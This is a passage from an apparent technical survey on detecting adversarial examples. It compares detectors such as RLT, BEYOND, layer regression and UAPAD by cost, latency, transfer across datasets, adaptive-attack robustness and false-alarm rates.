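| BYOL | 25.6 million | 31 times | 15 times | 3.21 times |
| SimSiam | 38.2 million | 47 times | 22 times | 4.8 times |
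| MoCo v3 | 215.7 million | 264 times | 125 times | 27 times |

The fourth classifier, ShuffleNet, falls between MobileNet and ResNet-110. The largest ratios arise partly because the classifiers are tiny. At four bytes per parameter, MobileNet takes 3.3 MB, BYOL 102 MB and MoCo v3 863 MB. BYOL's 102 MB is a serious burden for a small camera but not for a server.

### Storing reference sets

Detectors that compare an input with its nearest neighbours have to store the features of a reference sample. If the sample has n images with d features each, it takes n × d numbers. Yun and colleagues calculate the storage for 1,024 features:

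| Reference images | Features only | Features and full graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 million numbers | 2.0 million |
| 5,000 | 5.1 million | 30.1 million |
| 40,000 | 41.0 million | 1,641 million |

The full graph adds n² numbers, one for every pair of reference images. At four bytes per number, the features of 40,000 images take 164 MB, and the graph raises the total to 6.6 GB. This assumes that the detector stores every pair, including those with no link. If each image is linked only to its 20 nearest neighbours, the graph has 800,000 links instead of 1.6 billion entries, and storing only those links avoids most of the added storage.

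Comparing an input with all 40,000 sets of features takes about 41 million multiplications, less than a tenth of RLT's operations, so the main requirement of a plain reference set is memory. A Mahalanobis detector needs much less memory because it stores averages. With 100 classes and 512 features from one layer, it stores 51,200 numbers for the class means and 262,144 for the covariance matrix, about 1.3 MB in total. The version by Lee and colleagues needs more computation because it nudges the image towards a class, which takes a backward pass and another forward pass. If it does this separately at four layers, it adds four backward and four forward passes.

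### Repeated passes and mutation testing

The number of times a detector runs a large network is often a better guide to its computation than its number of parameters. These counts leave out the protected classifier's ordinary pass:

| Detector | Large-network passes added per input |
|---|---|
| Energy detector | None, only a very small network |
| FeatureLens | None |
| Feature squeezing | One classifier pass for each simplified version |
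| RLT | One classifier pass for each transformation |
| PID | One auxiliary-model pass |
| A4D | One CLIP image pass |
| GraphRectify | One pass through the old backbone |
| Response profiles | Three, if the protected classifier supplies the features |
| BEYOND | 51 encoder passes |

An older method needs even more computation. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, run an image through many slightly altered versions of the classifier, called mutants, and measure how often the label changes. Attacked images change label more often because many of them lie close to a boundary between classes, and altering the classifier moves those boundaries. In one test on CIFAR-10, an average of 5% of mutants changed the label of a clean image, compared with 22–48% for attacked images.

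The detector does not use a fixed number of mutants. After each one, it compares how well the results so far fit a high and a low rate of label changes, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. Wang and colleagues give the cost of a decision as

C = n(c_g + c_f),

where n is the number of mutants, c_g the time to generate one and c_f the time for one forward pass. Their measurements for CIFAR-10 give the following totals for four ways of altering the classifier:

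| Alteration | Mutants per decision | Time to generate one | Time per pass | Total with new mutants | Total with stored mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of some neurons' weights | 69 | 16.1 s | 0.3 ms | 19 minutes | 21 ms |
| Replace some weights with random values | 127 | 11.9 s | 0.4 ms | 25 minutes | 51 ms |
| Shuffle the weights within some neurons | 166 | 9.3 s | 0.4 ms | 26 minutes | 66 ms |
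| Exchange some neurons' weights | 284 | 9.5 s | 0.5 ms | 45 minutes | 142 ms |

Generating new mutants for every image is impractical, but Wang and colleagues note that a developer can make them in advance, which moves most of the computation from runtime to design time. Making 500 mutants by reversing signs takes 2.2 hours, and the developer has to repeat this for each new classifier. Storing the mutants need not take much memory. At a mutation rate of 0.5%, each one differs from the original in only about 40 of the classifier's 7,914 neurons, so a list of those neurons is enough to recreate it.

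The amount of computation also depends on the threshold. At its most sensitive setting, the sign-reversing version detected 90.6% of adversarial examples but also flagged 26% of clean images. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector needs more mutants to reach a decision.

### Measured delay

Delay is not proportional to the number of operations, since a GPU can process several copies of an image at once and small operations can leave it idle. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* gives times for processing one CIFAR-10 image at a time on an Nvidia A100. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence in its own label and adds almost no time to ordinary classification, so subtracting its time from another detector's gives an estimate of the time that detector adds.

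| Detector | Time per image | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 5.88 ms | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.01 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.12 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Response profile, original image only | 12.83 ms | 6.95 ms |
| Response profile with three altered copies | 29.27 ms | 23.39 ms |

The times on STL-10 are almost the same. They exclude the time taken to load the data and the model, which would add to the delay in a real service.

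The version that uses only the original image needs no additional pass through the large model, but it more than doubles the processing time because calculating the response profile takes about 7 ms, longer than running the model. More efficient code might shorten this calculation considerably. The three altered copies add 16.4 ms, or 5.5 ms each. Processing all four images together could reduce the delay, but not the number of operations.

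The copies improve detection. On CIFAR-10, removing the features based on them, along with one other feature, lowered the detection rate for PGD examples from 93% to 87% at a 5% false positive rate. The developer has to decide whether six percentage points justify more than doubling the time per image.

At high volume, even a small delay per image can add up to more computation than training required. An extra 23.39 ms per image amounts to 6.5 GPU hours per million images. A service that receives a million images a day would therefore use more computation running this detector each day than Moitra and colleagues used to train theirs.

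### When does a shared encoder save memory?

Suppose one encoder of 20.62 million parameters, the size Yun and colleagues list for BEYOND, could serve several datasets. Separate RLT detectors of 2.59 million parameters would reach the same total at

20.62 / 2.59 = 7.96,

or about eight datasets. With more than eight, the shared encoder would take less memory. This is a calculation and not a result, because the published BEYOND tests used a separate encoder for each dataset. Eight such encoders would take 165 million parameters.

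A shared encoder may also need a small part for each dataset, such as BEYOND's classification head. If the encoder has E parameters, each head h and each separate detector d, the break-even number of datasets is

K = E / (d − h).

With heads of 0.2 million parameters, K rises from 8.0 to 8.6, so sharing saves memory from the ninth dataset onwards.

The size of the separate detectors makes a much larger difference. Yun and colleagues reduced RLT's networks for ResNet-110 to about 74,000 parameters on CIFAR-100, and the ROC-AUC against PGD was still 0.996, compared with 0.998 for a version with 5.16 million parameters. About 280 of the smaller detectors take as much memory as the shared encoder. They might do worse against other attacks, and equally narrow networks did much worse with MobileNet, so the developer has to test them before counting on the memory saving.

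The memory comparison can reverse for large classifiers. For ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters, RLT's 80 recovery networks add about 29 million parameters, or 0.337 times the classifier's size. Two such detectors need more memory than one SimSiam encoder, which has 38.2 million parameters.

All of these calculations assume that the detectors share one machine. If the eight classifiers run on separate cameras, each camera needs its own copy of the encoder. The shared design then uses eight times as much memory as the separate detectors. It could still save labour, because the developer has only one network to maintain.

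### When does sharing cost less overall?

The total cost over a year depends on the number of datasets K, the number of refits per dataset R and the number of inputs Q. For separate detectors it is

K(b + R·f) + Q·q,

where b is the cost of building a detector for one dataset, f the cost of each refit and q the runtime cost per input. For a shared detector it is

S + K(b′ + R·f′) + Q·q′,

where S is the cost of building the shared part, b′ the cost of adapting it to a dataset for the first time, f′ the cost of each later adaptation and q′ its runtime cost per input. Sharing is cheaper when

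K[(b − b′) + R(f − f′)] > S + Q(q′ − q).

The left side is the design-time saving across all datasets, and the right side is the cost of building the shared part plus any extra runtime cost.

Here is an illustrative case with GPU hours at $2 and labour at $75 an hour. All the hours are assumptions:

| Task | Labour | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a separate detector (b) | 40 hours | 20 hours | $3,040 |
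| Refit a separate detector (f) | 16 hours | 10 hours | $1,220 |
| Build the shared part (S) | 240 hours | 200 hours | $18,400 |
| Adapt it to a dataset for the first time (b′) | 16 hours | 5 hours | $1,210 |
| Adapt it again later (f′) | 8 hours | 2 hours | $604 |

With eight datasets and four refits a year, separate detectors cost 8 × ($3,040 + 4 × $1,220) = $63,360 before runtime costs. The shared detector costs $18,400 + 8 × ($1,210 + 4 × $604) = $47,408, which is $15,952 less.

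The number of refits matters as much as the number of datasets. With four refits a year, sharing a detector saves money with five or more datasets if the runtime costs are equal. Without refits, sharing saves money only with 11 or more datasets.

A shared detector that is slower than the separate detectors can cancel out the saving. Suppose it adds as much time as the response-profile detector with three altered copies, while the separate detectors are as fast as the Mahalanobis detector. The measured difference of 23.15 ms per input would then cost $12.86 per million inputs, which would cancel out the $15,952 saving at about 1.24 billion inputs a year, or 3.4 million a day across all eight datasets. The response-profile detector is not a shared detector, and its timing is used only as an example of a slow one.

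The result is more sensitive to validation. A shared detector must still be tested against attacks on every new dataset before anyone can rely on it. If this testing raises the labour from 16 to 30 hours for the first adaptation and from 8 to 14 hours for each later one, sharing becomes worthwhile at 13 datasets instead of five. An estimate that counts only the training a shared detector avoids therefore overstates the benefit of sharing.

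False alarms can cost more than all the computation. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each flagged input, one additional percentage point in the false positive rate adds 10,000 reviews per million clean inputs. That is 28 hours of labour, or about $2,080, compared with $12.86 for the slower detector's additional GPU time. When people review the flagged inputs, the developer should add

Q · FPR · v

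to each side of the comparison, where v is the cost of one review and nearly all inputs are clean. A slow detector that raises slightly fewer false alarms at the same detection rate may then be the cheaper one.

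## Testing whether a shared detector is as accurate as a dataset-specific one

The cost formulas leave out differences in accuracy between detectors. To find out whether a shared detector is as accurate as dataset-specific ones, developers have to test both on the same datasets under the same conditions. Many published comparisons that seem to answer this question vary the attack or the classifier but keep the dataset fixed.

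### The test matrix and its four arms

A full test uses every dataset both as a source, on which developers train the detector, and as a target, on which they test it. The datasets should include very different kinds of image. CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet and a set of medical scans would give 16 pairs of source and target. In four pairs the source and target are the same, so the result is the accuracy of a dataset-specific detector. The other 12 show how accurate a detector is on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

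For each move, the test compares four versions of the detector, called arms. These are direct transfer, recalibration, refitting and retraining from scratch on the target. The table gives invented results for one move, with a target false positive rate of 5%:

| Arm | FPR | Detection rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 22% | 91% | 0.93 |
| Recalibration | 5% | 67% | 0.93 |
| Refitting | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
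| Retraining | 5% | 84% | 0.97 |

Direct transfer has the highest detection rate only because the old threshold flags 22% of clean images. After recalibration, the detection rate is 17 percentage points lower than with retraining. Refitting the model of clean images recovers 13 of those points, so most of the loss came from that model being outdated. Recovering the other four required adversarial examples from the new dataset.

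The test needs fewer arms for some detectors. For example, RLT learns only from clean data, so refitting all its parts already produces a dataset-specific detector, and the test doesn't need a separate retraining arm.

The retrained detector must also get enough data, training time and tuning, or the shared detector will look better than it is. This may have happened in the GraphRectify experiment, where the detectors trained from scratch had only a few rounds of training.

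### Keeping the other conditions equal

All four arms should protect the same classifier on a given target. Otherwise, a difference caused by the classifiers could be mistaken for a difference between shared and dataset-specific detectors. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues found that RLT had an ROC-AUC against PGD of 0.989 when fitted to a ResNet-18 and 0.845 when fitted to a ViT-B/16, although the ViT test used a larger perturbation budget.

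Testing a detector on a new dataset usually means changing the classifier too. GraphRectify's detector failed without adaptation when only the backbone changed, so if a detector failed after both changes, it would be hard to tell which one was responsible. One way to avoid this is to protect a CLIP-style model, which can keep the same backbone on every dataset. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* already protects such models on three datasets. Training it on one of them and testing it on the other two would isolate the effect of the dataset.

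The attacks need the same budget, number of steps and image size in every arm of the comparison. Researchers should also report how often each attack fools the classifier. In one CIFAR-10 test by Yun and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, the unprotected classifier still correctly classified 47% of C&W examples and 26% of FGSM examples, but none from PGD or AutoAttack. A detector could therefore have missed nearly half of the C&W examples with little harm. Reporting the detection rate for successful attacks alongside system robust accuracy helps distinguish such misses from those that lead to errors.

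The choice of clean images for calibration can affect the detection rate as much as the choice of detector. In a side experiment, Yun and colleagues tested a score that compares each altered image with its original, setting every threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The detection rate was 97.8% when the calibration images were horizontally flipped photographs, 79.8% when they were noisy photographs, and 88.4% when they included crops, flips and noise together. A comparison should therefore use the same clean images for every detector, and these should cover the ordinary variation that the system will meet.

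### Measuring more than ROC-AUC

The test should report detection rates at FPRs of 1% and 5%, because performance at low FPRs has little effect on ROC-AUC. FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. Suppose a detector scores 1% of clean images higher than every adversarial example and the other 99% lower. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, but it detects no adversarial examples at any FPR below 1%.

Comparing detection rates with ROC-AUC can also reveal inconsistent results. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.9999 for RLT against AutoAttack, which would lead a developer to expect almost no missed attacks. Another of their tests, with the same dataset and classifier and apparently the same budget, gives a detection rate of 88.9% at an FPR of 5% and only 93.9% at an FPR of 50%. The remaining 6.1% of adversarial examples scored below at least half of the clean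 images, so the ROC-AUC in that test was at most 0.97. The two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in how the detector was trained.

Measuring a low FPR accurately also requires many clean test images. If the true FPR is 1%, a test on 1,000 clean images will produce 10 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. With 10,000 images, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the relative error falls from about 30% to about 10%.

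### Deciding whether two detectors are equally accurate

Testing every detector on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a dataset-specific detector catches 900 of 1,000 adversarial examples and a shared detector catches 880. If the two sets of images were drawn independently, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the two-point gap. If both detectors saw the same 1,000 images, the standard error depends on how often they disagreed. If the dataset-specific detector alone caught 30 images and the shared detector alone caught 10, the standard error is only 0.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

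This covers chance in the choice of images but not in training, so developers should also train each detector several times with different random seeds. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three. GraphRectify's ROC-AUC was higher than that of training from scratch for every seed, by 0.037 on average. The standard deviation of this difference was 0.011, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.06. The interval is above zero, which indicates an advantage, but three runs were too few to tell whether it was trivial or substantial.

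A shared detector only needs to be nearly as accurate as a dataset-specific one. Developers should decide in advance how much accuracy they would give up, for instance two percentage points of detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The shared detector passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss in accuracy lies within that margin. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy test can miss a large difference.

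With four datasets, one complete run needs 16 detectors, one trained on each dataset and one refitted for each of the 12 moves between datasets, so five runs need 80. Each detector also needs its own adaptive attack, since an attack designed for the old version may be too weak against the refitted one.

### What recent papers change

The table shows what differs between training and testing in several recent studies. SAEgis is the sparse-autoencoder detector for vision-language models, and DAD is the method that Nayak and colleagues adapt to unlabelled images.

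| Work | What changes between training and testing | Versions of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| *FeatureLens* | Attack | Trained detector, used unchanged |
| GraphRectify, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Classifier and attack | Direct transfer, partial retraining, retraining from scratch |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | Attack | Separate detector for each dataset, used unchanged on new attacks |
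| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | Attack and classifier | Trained detector, used unchanged |
| SAEgis | Dataset | Apparently direct transfer, compared with results on the original dataset |
| Energy detector of Moitra and colleagues | Dataset | Recalibration, with retraining for comparison on CIFAR-100 |
| DAD | Dataset and classifier | Adaptation to a mixture of clean and attacked images |

A new attack is a much easier test for a detector than a new dataset, because the clean images still resemble those in the training data. Testing only on new attacks therefore cannot show whether a detector would raise false alarms on clean images from a new domain.

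The XGBoost version of *FeatureLens* averaged between 92.4% and 98.1% accuracy on other attacks, depending on the training attack, while two older detectors averaged between 82.6% and 85.7%. This is good evidence that simple image statistics work across the tested attacks. The details are less clear, because *FeatureLens* describes the DAmageNet images as used only for testing but also reports results for detectors trained on them, including the one that averaged 98.1%.

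GraphRectify comes closest to the design described above, except that it keeps the dataset fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same test images and random seeds for every version, and each attack took account of the detector. Averaged over the seeds, GraphRectify beat training from scratch in 127 of 180 combinations of dataset, move, amount of data and attack. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified only 70.8% of images correctly as clean or adversarial, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch. Its ROC-AUC was 0.877, but they don't report detection rates at a fixed FPR, and the rate at 1% FPR would probably be less impressive.

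*Provable Adversarial Detection* gives a mathematical argument that attacks leave a detectable inconsistency. Its detector compares the classifier's features with a rounded copy of the image. To make the copy, the method multiplies each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a power of ten, drops any remaining decimals and replaces the result with a neighbouring prime number. With a factor of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41, depending on a secret bit. Changing the value to 0.385 leaves the rounded copy the same but can still change the classifier's features. Larger changes alter both, but in different ways. The detector measures the mismatch between the two with Gromov–Wasserstein distances, which compare the arrangement of points in different spaces, and passes six measurements to a support vector machine.

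The proofs do not make the detector dataset-agnostic. The limits they set on what counts as normal depend on the typical distances between clean images, which differ between datasets. The detector also uses reference points computed from clean training images, and its support vector machine was trained on particular examples. Someone would still have to test the fitted detector on another dataset to find out how well it works there.

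Among the studies that change the dataset, Moitra and colleagues' gives the most direct support for sharing a detector, since their recalibrated detector did about as well on CIFAR-100 as detectors trained on that dataset. Agarwal and colleagues also tested DAMAD on different databases. But the main results for SAEgis, DAD and the energy detector each leave out at least one of the four arms, so we cannot tell from them how much of the accuracy comes from the transferred parts and how much from the adaptation.

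### BEYOND and RLT on ImageNet

Yun and colleagues provide the closest head-to-head comparison between a detector built on a general encoder and one fitted to a particular classifier. BEYOND uses an external self-supervised encoder to compare an image with altered copies of itself, while RLT uses small networks fitted to the protected classifier. The table gives ROC-AUCs, in per cent, for a DenseNet-121 classifier on ImageNet, averaged over five runs. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD.

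| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 97.59 | 96.26 | 95.46 |
| RLT | 97.60 | 99.99 | 91.19 |

BEYOND and RLT differ by 0.01 points on FGSM, less than the variation between runs. RLT is clearly better against PGD, and BEYOND against C&W. Their averages over the three attacks are almost equal, at 96.4 for BEYOND and 96.3 for RLT, so the choice depends on which attacks matter most.

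RLT's weakness against C&W comes partly from how it combines its two tests. Alone, the reconstruction test scored 92.18 and the output stability test 94.06, both higher than the combination. On CIFAR-10, BEYOND also did better than RLT against Square (99.27 compared with 95.95), but slightly worse against FGSM and AutoAttack.

Neither detector moved between datasets, so this comparison doesn't test a shared detector against a dataset-specific one. Yun and colleagues fitted RLT on clean ImageNet images, and BEYOND's encoder had also learned from ImageNet. Both results therefore belong in the part of the test matrix where the source and target are the same. They show that an external encoder can match modules fitted to the classifier, although it takes much longer to run, but they don't show that the encoder would be equally useful on other images.

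Researchers could turn this into a transfer test by keeping BEYOND's ImageNet encoder unchanged, fitting a new classification head for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and comparing the results with RLT fitted to each dataset. They should also test BEYOND with an encoder trained on the target dataset. Otherwise, a difference between the shared BEYOND and RLT could come from their designs rather than from sharing the encoder.

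Yun and colleagues describe RLT as transferring across classifier designs, with an average ROC-AUC above 0.97 on four convolutional networks, but they refitted it for each network.

### Results under adaptive attacks

The ranking of BEYOND and RLT also depends on how much the attacker knows and how much they are allowed to change the image. The table shows system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers who know the detector. The protected classifier is a ResNet-110 with either ordinary or adversarial training.

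| Attack and budget | Classifier | FPR | RLT | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD, 0.01 | Ordinary | 5% | 75.40% | 88.38% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, 8/255 | Ordinary | 5% | 33.70% | 13.80% |
| End-to-end attack, 8/255 | Ordinary | 5% | 20.7–23.4% | – |
| End-to-end attack, 8/255 | Ordinary | 25% | 44.5–54.3% | 19.5% |
| End-to-end attack, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 5% | 93.3–93.6% | – |
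| End-to-end attack, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 25% | 94.0–95.4% | 93.2% |

BEYOND is better at the smaller budget and RLT at the larger one, but neither adequately protects an ordinary classifier at 8/255. The end-to-end attack, which targets RLT's combined score directly, is stronger than Orthogonal-PGD and lowers RLT's system robust accuracy to just over 20%. The ranges cover three settings of that attack. BEYOND's figures under this attack are reported values, so the attacks on the two detectors may not have been equally strong.

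Changing the classifier makes far more difference than changing the detector. At an FPR of 25%, RLT leads BEYOND by 25 to 35 points with the ordinary classifier but by only about one or two points with the adversarially trained one. A comparison of detectors should therefore include both kinds of classifier.

These percentages cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack, so they leave out any clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. Some adversarially trained classifiers also do less well. In another adaptive test by Yun and colleagues, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 55.9% on its own and 83.1% with RLT.

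Single runs can also be misleading. At one setting of the end-to-end attack, RLT's system robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% averaged 20.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so one run could easily have given 13% or 29%.

Yun and colleagues also tested SimBA, an attack that uses the classifier's outputs but no gradients. Under this attack, robust accuracy was 5.5% for the unprotected classifier and 97.6% for the system with RLT at an FPR of 5%. SimBA did not use the detector's score, so this result shows only that RLT catches a gradient-free attack that does not target the detector, and it does not offset the poor results against informed attackers.

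### Does sharing raise the stakes of a failure?

If many systems use the same detector, an attacker who learns to evade it on one system has an advantage against all the others. Attackers also have more reason to study a detector that protects many targets. Suppose, for example, that ten systems each have their own detector, and each detector has an independent 10% chance of being defeated within a year. On average, one system will lose its protection, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If the ten systems share one detector with the same 10% chance of being defeated, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten lose their protection is 10%.

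On the same figures, the chance that at least one of the ten separate detectors fails is 65%, compared with 10% for the shared one. Sharing is therefore safer if a single breach is enough to cause serious harm, for instance because all ten systems give access to the same records. It is more dangerous when the harm comes from many systems failing at once.

A shared detector may also be harder to defeat. An organisation with 200 hours for adaptive testing can spend all of them on one shared detector or 20 on each of ten dataset-specific ones. When researchers find a weakness in a shared detector, one correction can protect every system that uses it, although each system will have to be validated again.

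Separate detectors are rarely independent either, because the same team often builds them with the same method and training attacks. Experiments by Yun and colleagues, which attacked individual parts of RLT, give a rough idea of how far a weakness can spread. With the output-stability test as the detector and an FPR of 50%, system robust accuracy was 46.5% when the attack targeted that test and 64.5% when it targeted the reconstruction test. Using a detector that the attack did not target therefore helped, but the protection was far from complete. Both tests examine the same classifier, so detectors for different datasets may have less in common.

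Systems that share a detector can still have their own classifiers. An attacker has to fool each classifier, so an altered image that works against one system may fail against the next. The attacker can mainly reuse knowledge of how to evade the detector. Systems could also share a detection method but keep some details separate. For example, the rounding step in *Provable Adversarial Detection* uses secret bits, and each system could choose its own. This would need testing, because new bits could change the detector's scores, and keeping them secret might not hinder a determined attacker.

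Developers can measure how much sharing a detector increases the risk that one attack works on several systems. They can create adversarial examples that pass the detector on one system, then test the same attack method on the others, once with a shared detector and once with separate ones. If the attack succeeds almost as often against separate detectors as against the shared one, keeping them separate adds little safety.

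### False alarms when attacks are rare

Research datasets often contain as many adversarial examples as clean images, but attacks are much rarer in most real systems. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can therefore be much less useful than it seems.

RLT is a realistic example. Yun and colleagues report that it detects 57.67% of FGSM attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%, and 86.79% at an FPR of 5%. These rates and their results at higher FPRs imply a ROC-AUC of about 0.97. The table applies the two detection rates and their FPRs to 100,000 inputs, first with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs and then with one adversarial input in every thousand.

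| Adversarial inputs | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | 28,835 | 500 | 98.3% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 43,395 | 2,500 | 94.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 58 | 999 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

The detector and both thresholds are the same throughout. In the balanced test, nearly every flagged input is an attack. When attacks are rare, the 5% threshold produces about 57 false alarms for every attack it catches, because even a small share of the 99,900 clean inputs amounts to many false alarms.

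The general formula for the share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the FPR. A change in p has no effect on the ROC-AUC.

Moving from the 1% to the 5% threshold catches 29 more attacks but adds 3,996 false alarms, or about 138 for each additional attack. This may be worthwhile if a missed attack could injure someone and a review takes ten seconds, but it would be hard to justify for a photo-sorting service.

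For at least half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, a detector that catches 87 of the 100 attacks could raise at most 87 false alarms, an FPR of about 0.09%. RLT's detection rate would probably be much lower at that FPR, since it already falls to 58% at an FPR of 1%. Confirming such a low FPR would also take a large test, because even 100,000 clean images would produce only about 90 false alarms.

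A second detector can reduce the number of flagged inputs that people have to review. Suppose it checks the 5,082 inputs that RLT flags at the 5% threshold, catches 90% of the attacks among them and has an FPR of 5%. If its mistakes are unrelated to RLT's, about 78 attacks and 250 false alarms are left for review, so almost a quarter of those inputs are attacks. But many more false alarms will remain if both detectors react to the same grainy or unusual photographs, so developers should measure the second detector's FPR on clean images that RLT has already flagged.

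## Detecting attacks on text, speech and video models

Developers who protect speech, video or text models also have to choose between one detector per dataset and one for all datasets. Some detection methods work on several kinds of data but need new training for each model. Classifiers that screen prompts to language models come closer to a shared detector, because many services can run the same trained classifier on very different prompts.

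### Layer regression

Mumcu and Yilmaz introduced layer regression (LR) in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2024) and published an extended version as *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (2025). An attack makes a tiny change to the input that causes a large change in the output, so the later layers of the attacked model should change more than the early ones. Mumcu and Yilmaz presented this as a theorem in 2024 but only as a conjecture in 2025, supported by measurements on one classifier.

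RLT, the detector by Yun and colleagues, reconstructs early layers from the last one. LR works in the opposite direction:

1. Choose three early or middle layers of the protected model and join a portion of each one's output into a list, v.
2. Train a small network, m, on clean inputs to predict z, the features just before the model's final decision, from v.
3. Score each new input by the mean squared difference between m(v) and z, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold.

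If m predicts features of 1 and 2 and the model produces 1.1 and 1.9, the score is 0.01. If the model produces 3 and 0, the score is 4.

The choice of layers involves a compromise. The first layers change little under attack, but it is hard to predict the final features from them. Layers near the end make prediction easier, but the attack has already changed them, so the prediction can shift along with the features and the error stays small. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices for the transformer DeiT on CIFAR-100. These are the ROC-AUCs against PGD and against PIF, an attack that perturbs the image in patches:

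| Attention layers used | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8, 13 and 17 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

They used layers 5, 6 and 7 for DeiT on CIFAR-100 but 8, 13 and 17 on ImageNet, so even the choice of layers can depend on the dataset. LR trains only on clean data, but this comparison required adversarial examples. The ROC-AUCs for the chosen layers also exactly match those in the main results, so the choice may have relied on the test images. If it did, the main results for DeiT on CIFAR-100 are somewhat optimistic.

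### LR on images

The 2024 image tests cover 672 combinations of two datasets, six classifiers, seven attacks and eight detectors, and 84 of these use LR. Mumcu and Yilmaz report an "average detection performance" of 97.6% for LR and 82.9% for the next best detector. These figures are average ROC-AUCs, not detection rates. The test sets contained only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly and adversarial images that it misclassified.

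The next best detector was VLAD, which compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a general image-text model. VLAD's ROC-AUC averaged 0.893 on ImageNet but 0.765 on CIFAR-100, while LR's averaged 0.982 and 0.970. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest that CLIP causes the drop, since VLAD fails when an attack also fools CLIP.

LR's lead looks much larger in the 2025 version (0.98 compared with 0.64), mainly because the main comparison no longer includes VLAD. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested VLAD separately, along with EPS-AD, a detector that uses a pretrained image generator, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers. VLAD averaged 0.88, and LR and EPS-AD both averaged 0.99. EPS-AD took 3 seconds per image, VLAD 0.14 seconds and LR 0.0004 seconds. By these timings, LR is about 7,500 times as fast as EPS-AD, although the paper gives the ratio as 1.3 million.

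### What LR trains in each domain

LR needs a new prediction network for each combination of model and dataset, so each trained detector is dataset-specific. "Universal" in the title describes the method.

| Data | Protected models | Clean data for training | Attacks | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6 | 40,000 images | 7 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 50,000 images | 7 | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | About 39,000 images | 4 | 0.96 |
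| Videos of human actions | 2 | About 6,000 clips | 2 | 0.93 |
| Speech | 1 | 2,000 clips | 1 | 0.99 |

The number of video clips is based on the assumption that Mumcu and Yilmaz trained on the 80% they did not use for testing. The table covers 16 separately trained networks, none of which was transferred to another dataset.

The video and speech tests are much smaller than the image tests. On video, LR's ROC-AUC was 0.95–0.99 against a version of PGD and 0.89–0.92 against Flick, an attack that changes the colours of the frames. VLAD averaged 0.91 and was slightly better than LR in one of the four settings. On speech, LR's ROC-AUC was 0.99, but the test used only 500 clips, one model and the one-step attack FGSM, and didn't compare LR with any other detector. This result is weak evidence of how well LR would detect stronger attacks on speech models.

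One pair of examples suggests that LR does not simply flag recordings that are hard to transcribe, which was a possibility because speech models produce transcripts instead of class labels. An attacked clip with a word error rate of 0.4 scored 1.6, while a clean clip with a higher word error rate, 0.5, scored 0.13.

The 2024 version sets the threshold on the same clean inputs used to train the network, so the false positive rate on new inputs will probably exceed the target.

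LR's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81 under an adaptive attack on an image classifier. It was 0.81 at both the smallest perturbation budget, 4/255, and the largest, 128/255. This is suspicious because the larger budget allows every altered image that the smaller one does, and more, so evasion should be easier. LR also joined the layer outputs in random order during this test, which may have hindered the attack without making evasion impossible. A better attack might therefore lower the ROC-AUC further.

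### UAPAD: detecting altered text without the training data

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with others of similar meaning until the label changes. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces UAPAD, which detects such texts without the classifier's training data. This is useful when a company supplies a trained model but cannot share the customer data used to train it.

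UAPAD works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words. It uses a universal adversarial perturbation, δ, a single vector that changes the model's label when added to most inputs. The method has three steps:

1. Take texts from an unrelated dataset and adjust their embeddings until the classifier is more than 85% confident in its label for each one.
2. Start with a random δ and adjust it to increase the classifier's total error on these inputs, while keeping the length of δ fixed.
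3. Classify each new text x with and without half of δ, and flag it if the labels differ, so that f(x) ≠ f(x + 0.5δ).

One way to detect adversarial texts assumes that they lie closer to a boundary between classes than clean texts do. An attacker who wants to keep a text similar to the original has little reason to push it far past the boundary, so a small further change can alter the label again.

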